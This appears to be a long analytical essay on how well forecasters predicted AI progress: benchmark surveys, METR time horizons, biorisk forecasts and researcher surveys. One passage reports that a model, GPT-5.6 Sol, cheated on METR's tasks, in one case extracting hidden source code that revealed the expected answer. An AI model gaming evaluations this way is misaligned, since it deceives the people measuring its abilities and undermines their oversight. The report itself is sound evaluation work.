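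Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI. An analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy pooled the AI questions from Metaculus tournaments and found no overall bias. Outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles of the crowd's forecasts, a sign of good calibration. But the analysis used the crowd's forecasts from when each question closed, by which time forecasters may have seen months of news that entrants in the 2021 contest had to predict. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how well people can foresee AI progress years ahead.

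## One-year forecasts for the end of 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey had to forecast only about one year ahead, compared with up to four years in the 2021 contest. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and every question was about the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were much closer to the results than the 2021 forecasts for MATH had been. They did worse on questions about money, public opinion and dangerous abilities.

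### Who answered

Most of the 421 respondents were junior and none were selected for their knowledge, so "expert" is the wrong word for most of them. A few well-known forecasters also took part and did well, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

Half of the respondents expected AI to outdo human workers by 2030, and another 40% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI describes this as a forecast about every task, but Binksmith and colleagues asked about every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work.

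Where even these respondents underestimated AI progress, most AI researchers would probably have underestimated it more.

The accurate benchmark forecasts give little support to the idea that human-level AI is on track for 2030, although the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, remarks that they would "naively" suggest it. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it by 2030. The first group averaged 0.059 on the survey's accuracy scale and the second averaged −0.014, but individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still doubt that high scores will let AI replace workers.

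### Five benchmarks

The starting scores below are from before OpenAI announced o3. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% credible intervals that contained the result.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 87.0% |
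| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 76.5% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, but the recorded OSWorld result was still 66.3% at the time. With the later OSWorld figure, models beat the median forecast by more than 12 points on two of the five benchmarks and fell clearly short on one.

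A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some thought the tasks looked hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because strong results on a hacking test would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The recorded score would then have understated the models' abilities. However, Anthropic published its own score, which was the highest.

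Respondents gave good reasons for expecting fast progress on SWE-bench Verified. They thought coding suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also knew that companies were competing to top this benchmark, and they pointed out that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks these reasons were broadly correct and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 80.9%.

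Many respondents may have forecast too high partly because they started from a score that didn't count. OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3, but according to Binksmith and colleagues that was the best of five attempts at each problem, while the question allowed only one. The best valid score in December 2024 was 62%. A forecast of 88% is about 16 points above 71.7%. Adding the same gain to 62% gives 78%, which would have been slightly too low.

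Forecasts for OSWorld depended on what respondents thought made the tasks difficult. Optimists saw engineering problems that companies could solve with enough work. Pessimists thought the tasks required a model to understand what was on the screen, which language models did badly. Epoch AI says the pessimists overrated this obstacle because a model can do much of the work without the graphical interface, though few people knew that at the time. The final score was almost the same as the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved on the original tasks.

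The RE-Bench forecast was bold when compared with human scores. Human specialists given eight hours per task had a median score of 0.66 and a 90th percentile of 1.22, so respondents expected AI to go in one year from slightly below a typical specialist to not far below the top 10%, which is what happened. The comparison isn't exact, because the best model at the end of 2024 got its score by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task and keeping the best one. Respondents who forecast 1.2 or more thought companies would train models heavily for such tasks, which give quick feedback on whether a change has worked. Most of those who forecast less than 0.9 gave no real argument.

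Respondents also estimated their own uncertainty well. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of their 80% intervals contained the result. The share for OSWorld was probably calculated with the old figure, however, and may now be lower. Fewer than four in ten respondents gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

### Before and after o3

The group's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the individual forecasters' intervals did not contain the actual result. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was seven points off, but only 13% of the intervals missed.

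Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave much lower forecasts than those who answered afterwards. When the survey opened, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. After the o3 announcement about three weeks later, the organisers changed the starting score to 24%, which they marked as unconfirmed because they had to guess how much the computing had cost. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. That puts the two medians at roughly 10% and 50%, and the early forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024.

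Much of the accuracy of the overall 40% median therefore comes from the mix of early and late answers. The same respondents would have looked far too cautious if the AI Digest had closed its survey before the announcement, and somewhat too optimistic if it had opened the survey afterwards.

Late respondents seem to have read too much into one jump. Epoch AI's analysis seems to have made the same mistake when it predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. At the time even 75% seemed defensible, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems would get close to that. But the levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because models can guess some answers from an informal argument without a full solution. The 15 forecasters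 in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* overestimated the score by even more, forecasting 65.7%.

Another reason for caution about the jump was that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to its problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Binksmith and colleagues mention this access but don't suggest that OpenAI trained on the material.

The announcement also raised forecasts for RE-Bench, and it seems to have given later respondents an advantage on the leaderboard. The organisers ranked 413 people, of whom 138, or a third, had answered before the announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall and eighth among these early respondents, so they made up only about a fifth of the top 41.

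Kokotajlo's colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen also did well, finishing 10th and 16th. Both were helped by expecting faster progress on Cybench than most people did. Their worst errors were overestimates of progress, Vollmer's on SWE-bench Verified and Larsen's on RE-Bench. Eli Lifland, a colleague of all three, settled the questions and chose the scoring method. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, but was still judging colleagues' forecasts.

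### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI rated each model's risk before safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The AI Digest asked whether the ratings would rise by the end of 2025.

| Rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least medium for cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
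| At least medium for model autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| At least high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 30% | Yes |
| At least high for persuasion | 40% | Void |

The three probabilities that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though respondents were on the right side of 50% for two of the three.

In early 2025, OpenAI's research tool Deep Research received a medium rating for cybersecurity, and o3-mini received one for autonomy. The timing was lucky for the organisers, because OpenAI replaced the framework in April and abolished the low and medium ratings, so a later model could not have settled either question.

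OpenAI also removed persuasion, so that question is void. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria and chose to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations. The 40% forecast therefore can't be scored, and the void question provides no evidence of how persuasive models became.

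The question about biological risks became harder to settle because OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological risks elsewhere and redefined the high rating. A model now earned that rating if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare this question ambiguous too, but the organisers eventually settled it as yes.

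Epoch AI names GPT-5.2 as the model that met the standard, but it wasn't the first. In July 2025, OpenAI gave the rating to ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a virtual computer. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that no earlier OpenAI product had received it. OpenAI then gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating.

Whether respondents underestimated what the models could do is less clear. Many of them doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help, and Epoch AI says they were wrong. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold and was applying the rating as a precaution. Respondents were forecasting what OpenAI would report, so a respondent could have judged the model's abilities correctly and still missed because OpenAI was more cautious than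 expected.

### Revenue and public concern

Respondents made their largest error on the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure, the lowest share in the survey. Revenue is a rough sign of whether customers find the models useful, though it isn't itself an ability.

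Misreading the question doesn't seem to explain the error. Respondents who forecast total revenue for the year instead of annualized revenue would have given too low a figure, but of the 33 people who explained their answers, only two clearly did this, while nine clearly forecast annualized revenue.

An outdated starting figure explains more of the error. Respondents saw a revenue total of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, and applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. By this estimate, the old figure accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone expected. Respondents had also read that OpenAI projected $11.6 billion in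 revenue for 2025, which made $16 billion for three companies look reasonable.

By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 about 0.4% named the advancement of computers or technology. The median forecast was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%. A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number. The measure is also imprecise, since a person who fears losing a job to AI may well name unemployment instead.

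### Cotra's review of her own forecasts

Cotra registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence a little over a year later. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 soon made her forecast look too low. She did fine on OpenAI's risk ratings and overestimated public concern. She still came third, which suggests that individual forecasts missed by much more than the group's medians did.

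Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low, and revenue was also the group's largest error. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking about total revenue for 2025, which was close to $17 billion. She then realized that she had probably just multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth rate. Her error therefore had the same two causes as everyone else's, a low starting figure and unexpectedly fast growth.

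Cotra notes that her errors went against the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. The survey's median forecasts contradict only the second half of that view, since they were somewhat too low on benchmarks overall and far too low on revenue.

By early March 2026, Cotra already thought her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was "clearly too conservative", according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Her 2025 forecasts about benchmarks had been too optimistic. For 2026, she had also listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, and she expected to be right about four in each list. In July, AI systems solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which was on the first list. The second list included writing a paper good enough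 for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. During the summer she decided that AI had done this too, though on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

### When AI would match virologists

While the AI Digest survey was open, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with stronger credentials a harder question. TIME reports that it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, but their expertise was in biology rather than AI.

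The institute asked respondents to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000 people. Respondents then estimated the risk again, assuming that AI had reached each of several abilities. One scenario was that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without any such assumption and 1.5% if AI reached that level.

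*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected a model to match the top team of virologists after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with the non-profit SecureBio to compare models with the virologists. By April 2025, months after the survey, the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported that o3 had already matched the top team.

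The biologists' forecast was off by more than five years and was proven wrong within months, a far worse error than any in the AI Digest survey. But the biologists had a harder task. AI Digest gave its respondents a starting score for every benchmark, while SecureBio had not yet published its results on the virology test. OpenAI had announced o3 by the time most of the biologists answered, so a model with the ability may already have existed. If so, they were wrong mainly about what AI could already do, and only partly about how fast it would improve.

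The virology test was one of thirteen scenarios, and most experts expected the abilities in them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One of these abilities arrived in 2025 and a second probably did, but it is too early to know whether any will arrive later than forecast. Even so, if the forecasts were well calibrated, an ability should rarely arrive five years early, within months of the forecast.

Forecasters later erred in the other direction when predicting the results of a laboratory trial. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were in, the institute asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three of the most important tasks. Parry, Williams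 and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and about four in the other. The trial is strong evidence against the large benefit respondents expected, but it can't rule out a small one. It also weakens Epoch AI's case that forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help novices, because a beginner may fail to carry out a model's advice even when the model gives better advice than a virologist on a written test.

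Superforecasters came closest, which they had not done on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, and virologists were furthest off. The groups were small, so chance could explain much of the gap. The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed without AI. Adding AI raised their median forecast by only 10 points, compared with 15 points for respondents as a whole.

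The 77 respondents answered after SecureBio's results were public, and their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The earlier experts' reasoning implied an estimate nearer 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this is only weak evidence that people revise their forecasts less than they say they will.

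Parry and colleagues report that, after seeing the trial's results, respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts rely heavily on a single trial of models from mid-2025, much as the late FrontierMath forecasts relied on o3.

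## GPT-5 against the forecasts made for it

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A forecast of the best score by a given date covers every company's models, but a forecast for a named model also depends on which model its developer gives that name. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI considered using the name for o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 but found that each fell short of what it wanted. If OpenAI had released o3 as GPT-5, people would probably remember GPT-5 as a leap, even though AI would have been no more capable.

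Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that OpenAI needed GPT-5 both to support the talk of AGI that helps it raise money and to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of users. In ChatGPT, a router sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. METR tested the reasoning model, so its results describe GPT-5 at its best rather than what most users saw.

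### What forecasters expected

A few weeks before GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research forecast on the forum LessWrong that METR would measure the model's 50% time horizon at 2.75 hours. OpenAI had released o3, with a horizon of about 1.5 hours, some four months before GPT-5 was due. Horizons had recently doubled about every four months, so extrapolating the trend gave three hours. Greenblatt lowered this slightly, partly because Claude Opus 4 had done worse than expected. Greenblatt had originally forecast 3.5 hours, in the mistaken belief that o3's horizon was two hours.

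Traders on the prediction market Manifold expected about the same, according to a commenter in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. The commenter gives 2.75 hours as the median on both Manifold and LessWrong, but the LessWrong figure was the median of one person's forecast.

METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes against a forecast of 165. In doublings, the shortfall was

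log₂(165 / 137) ≈ 0.27.

That is about two months of progress if horizons double every seven months, and about one month if they double every four. The commenter adds that the day before the release, Manifold's traders gave a result this low about a 35% chance. Events given that chance by a calibrated forecaster should happen about one time in three, so this result is only weak evidence that the market forecast badly.

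Wildeford's statistical model predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's result was well inside that interval, but Wildeford published these figures after the result was known, so they are weaker evidence of foresight. On SWE-bench Verified, someone in the LessWrong thread guessed a score in the low 80s, and OpenAI reported about 75%. All of these forecasts were somewhat too high.

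The shortfall in the time horizon may not be real, however. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from about 1 to 4.5 hours. When METR moved to its larger task set in January 2026, its estimate rose to 214 minutes, well above the forecast. METR's estimate for o3, the starting point of the forecast, rose as well, so the higher figure for GPT-5 does not show that Greenblatt was too cautious.

Extending a trend amounts to forecasting a ratio, and Greenblatt expected GPT-5's horizon to be 1.83 times o3's. The ratio was 1.47 on the old tasks and, according to METR's figures, 1.77 on the new ones. Multiplying o3's new figure by 1.83 gives 222 minutes, eight more than METR measured for GPT-5. At either doubling rate, that shortfall equals less than two weeks of progress.

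Faulty tasks could also explain some of the original gap. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that dropping seven problematic tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes. That is almost exactly Wildeford's prediction, but METR warns that the procedure is heavily biased. METR looked for faults only in tasks a model had failed, so removing them was bound to raise the horizon.

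### Disappointing, on trend or a big step

Journalists judged GPT-5 much more harshly than the forecasters did. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites New Scientist, which wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times, which asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

Comparisons between GPT-5 and the other models on sale supported this view. Wildeford notes that in Epoch AI's tests GPT-5 did worse than Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified and about as well as its rivals on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists the model's score on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as 10%, behind the 16% of xAI's Grok 4. The mathematician Daniel Litt didn't find it noticeably better for mathematical work. OpenAI made the impression worse by showing mislabeled charts, giving faulty live demonstrations, and abruptly withdrawing its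 older models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using GPT-5 to having a PhD-level adviser on any topic.

But GPT-5 still led on broader measures. It ranked first among the 136 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time, with a score of 150 on Epoch AI's combined index. An OpenAI model from 10 June and Grok 4 both scored 147. The three-point lead is slightly more than the gain of about 2.5 points one would expect in the 58 days since 10 June at 15.5 points a year, the rate at which the index was rising at the end of 2025.

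Wildeford and Interconnects both concluded that GPT-5 was on trend. Wildeford based this on GPT-5's time horizon and its FrontierMath score, a record about as high as past progress suggested. Interconnects called GPT-5 a solid step along the trend line and "nothing like a step change", and pointed out that steps look smaller when companies release models more often.

Obsolete instead compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65% in the results that Obsolete cites. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5, presumably because the test setup was different. Processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5.

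METR's original estimates provide a common scale for all these comparisons. The last column of the table shows how fast horizons would have to double to get from the older model's to GPT-5's in the time between their releases.

| Older model | Released before GPT-5 | Its 50% horizon | GPT-5's horizon as a multiple | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 month | 109 minutes | 1.3 | 2.8 months |
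| o3 | 3.7 months | 94 minutes | 1.5 | 6.7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 months | 56 minutes | 2.5 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 5.4 minutes | 26 | 6.2 months |

The multiples range from 1.3 to 26, which is why people could call the same model a disappointment or a huge advance. Adjusting for elapsed time removes most of the disagreement. None of the four comparisons gives a doubling time longer than the historical seven months, so on this measure the press was wrong to say GPT-5 showed a slowdown. The comparison with Grok 4 deserves little weight because its rate is calculated from a small, uncertain difference over one month.

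The choice of which older model to compare GPT-5 with can also decide a bet. The Manifold market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* covered any period of at least four months before 2026. The increase in horizon from o3 to GPT-5 suggests a doubling time of more than six months. But a commenter argued that the market couldn't resolve as yes yet, because GPT-5 had more than doubled the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was less than six months old.

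New Scientist's reporter told Obsolete that GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 on two benchmarks were smaller than GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. On MMLU, GPT-4 had already scored 86%, so no successor could gain more than 14 percentage points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points, but GPT-5 failed only a fifth as many problems as GPT-4.

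The time horizon grew slightly faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though Obsolete concedes that its figures suggest a relative slowdown. It calculates that the horizon grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the first step took 34 months and the second took 29. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and about every six months after it.

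The verdicts mattered outside the industry. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Trump soon afterwards allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Obsolete suggests that the disappointment may have led to the chip decision. The order of events is weak evidence for that, but Sacks was certainly drawing a large conclusion from one release.

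### Greenblatt's first revision

Greenblatt also became more sceptical of very fast progress. At the start of 2025, he had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers this to about 15%, and lowers the chance of this happening by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

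The forecast had allowed for a burst of progress in 2025, because companies were completing much larger training runs and expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Greenblatt thought this might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was slower than that. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and a single jump when OpenAI released o3 might have accounted for the faster growth.

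The new figure of 15% depends on the 80% horizon, which was about 25 minutes for GPT-5. That horizon would have to double between eight and nine times to reach tasks that take a person a working month. Greenblatt expected each doubling to take about 170 days, so the month-long horizon would arrive in about four years. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt put the chance of that at 25%. Even then, AI would probably need more than another year to be able to do all research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months more to be able to do all AI research.

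Steady progress also made the trend easier to trust, which gave Greenblatt a reason to be more confident about 2033, but the lack of a burst outweighed this. A reader of Wildeford's post pointed out that forecasts of dates usually have a long tail of late years, so their mean is later than their median. If an on-trend result only makes the forecaster more certain, the mean should stay the same and the median should move slightly later. Wildeford had left the median for AGI at 2033.

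One reader asked whether Greenblatt was inferring too much from a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap instead of as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that the change in his views "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release was just an occasion to write up the year's evidence. Wildeford, by contrast, relied heavily on that one release, arguing that if reinforcement learning could produce extremely fast progress, "GPT-5 should have leapt".

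### The releases that followed

In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the next OpenAI model after GPT-5 with a published time horizon. METR called the result on trend because it fell between the values that the seven-month and four-month trends in its original paper gave for that date. Measured from GPT-5, however, the doubling time was about 14 months, twice that of the historical trend, which seemed to confirm the sceptics' view. METR's trends started from older models, so the slow growth after GPT-5 had less effect on its comparison.

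METR also forecast a cautious upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It used the 97.5th percentile of its projections and allowed for OpenAI having similar models in-house before release. The bound seems to have held. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came later and measured 11.3 hours under METR's standard scoring, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

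METR's standard scoring treats cheating as failure, and METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave information about the expected answer. If METR had counted such runs as successes, Sol's horizon would have been beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. The same change would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Anyone who forecasts a named model's horizon now has to say how cheating will be scored.

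While OpenAI's own models improved gradually, the overall record rose much faster than traders expected. Some time after GPT-5's release, Manifold's market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025) gave these odds:

| Best 50% horizon of any model released by 31 August 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 15% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 27% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 27% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 16% |
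| 16 to 24 hours | 11% |
| 24 hours or more | 4% |

The traders' median forecast was about nine hours, which meant two doublings of GPT-5's time horizon in just under 13 months. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026. METR's corrected estimate for it was 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute short of the next forecast range. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. If that model's horizon was above 16 hours, as the warning suggests, it fell in a part of the scale to which traders had given only a 15% probability.

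Both of these models came from Anthropic, so someone who forecast only OpenAI's next few releases could have been right about all of them and still have badly underestimated the state of the art.

A question about the record also depends less on any one release. Another Manifold question was whether AI would go from tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to tasks of one to four hours in less than a year. Its author proposed settling it as yes because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes in October 2024 and GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025. The author chose the exact thresholds, 30 minutes and two hours, only after seeing the results. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-5, the answer would still have been yes in September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes.

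### Greenblatt's second revision

By early 2026, Greenblatt had raised his forecast again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) nearly doubles his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to perhaps 26%. This almost reverses his earlier cut and returns the forecast to about where it was at the start of 2025, although the deadline was now over a year closer.

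Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex had done significantly better than Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt didn't see this as a strong reason to revise, since some models are bound to improve more than others. Greenblatt was persuaded when Opus 4.6 beat expectations again, and OpenAI's next Codex models probably did too. With the late releases included, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, well below the 135 days calculated in August.

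Greenblatt had also seen AI complete software projects much larger than METR's tasks, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. Progress on these projects is easy and cheap to check, and they don't require many new ideas. A model can write tests, fix the faults they reveal and repeat. A bad decision does little harm because the tests will probably expose it. In Greenblatt's own trials on two such projects, models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was low quality.

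Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's. The new estimate was about 20 times as long, and possibly over 100. The forecast of GPT-5's horizon had been nearly right, but Greenblatt had underestimated how much more models could do outside METR's tasks. A forecast of a score can therefore be accurate even if people draw the wrong conclusions from the score.

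Some evidence pointed the other way. On a research task that required improving something already well optimized, the model made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Greenblatt thought this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks, and described the new probabilities as "pretty reflectively unstable".

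### How much one release can tell us

A rough calculation shows which of these conclusions GPT-5 could support. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the uncertainty in a model's horizon is often a factor of two in both directions. Treating that range as a 95% interval gives a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The calculation assumes that errors, measured in doublings, are normally distributed, and it starts from METR's original figure of 94 minutes for o3.

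A seven-month doubling time then predicts 136 minutes for GPT-5, and a four-month doubling time predicts 179. METR's original result of 138 minutes is almost exactly what the slower trend predicts, but it is only 1.3 times as likely under that trend as under the faster one. Someone who had thought the two trends equally likely should have raised the probability of the slower one to 57%. With METR's revised figures for both models, the result is instead 1.2 times as likely under the four-month trend.

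GPT-5's result was strong evidence against a sudden leap. Before the release, Greenblatt had said that a time horizon of more than six hours would indicate a jump far above trend. On the original figures, the result was about 46 times as likely under the seven-month doubling trend as under a theory that predicted six hours. Wildeford was therefore justified in ruling out an explosive jump in August 2025. Interconnects went further and expected capabilities to improve "a bit more slowly" on benchmarks, but one on-trend result couldn't establish that.

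This calculation is rough. METR's errors for o3 and GPT-5 partly cancel because both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison is more precise than these ratios suggest. But a model can depart from the trend because its developer wanted it to be cheap, which makes it weaker evidence about the pace of the whole field.

The two trends were hard to tell apart mainly because GPT-5 came out only 3.7 months after o3, too soon for them to diverge. For Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nearly ten months after o3, the seven-month trend predicted about 5.3 hours and the four-month trend about 10.8, starting from the revised figure for o3. Even with a larger allowance for error, METR's estimate of 12 hours was about seven times as likely under the four-month trend as under the seven-month trend.

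## Researcher surveys and the LEAP expert panel, checked in 2026

The forecasts for GPT-5 came from a few people who follow METR's results closely. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute have surveyed much larger groups, often asking about dates ten or thirty years away. By late 2026, enough had happened to check some of the answers.

### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first round had 352 respondents and the latest had 1,580, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the organisers kept nearly all the questions the same between rounds. The accuracy of the oldest answers is therefore some guide to how far we should trust the newer ones.

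The 2016 respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the answers in the fixed-probabilities framing six and a half years later. To allow a year for the survey's loose definition of "feasible", Levermore scored what the respondents had expected within five and a half years.

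Levermore judged that AI had managed 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but that baseline is easy to beat when two thirds of the events didn't happen. A better baseline is a forecaster who also expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be. That forecaster would give every task a 28% chance and score 0.216. The researchers' skill score against this baseline is about 0.12, which suggests they knew a little about which tasks AI would manage.

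Levermore also tested shifting all the forecast dates. Making every date 1.5 times earlier or later worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, and making the dates just 1.2 times later gave 0.25. These results make the researchers' judgment of the speed of progress look almost perfect, partly because of the scoring method. Levermore usually rounded each forecast down to the last probability the researchers had given, and didn't fit curves to the answers. If they gave a task a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within five, Levermore would count that as a 50% forecast at five and a half years. Making the dates 1.2 times later moves the 50% point to six years, so the forecast at five and a half years counts as only 10%. Most tasks had an answer at exactly five years, so a small shift could change many forecasts at once.

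The count of ten is also uncertain, with Levermore's 90% interval running from 7 to 15. This is partly because the question was about what labs *could* do, and the only evidence was what they had shown in public. If the right number was 15, the researchers had greatly underestimated progress. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The review appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so it doesn't cover the years since, when the time horizons METR measures have grown faster.

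### Milestones from 2023 and 2024

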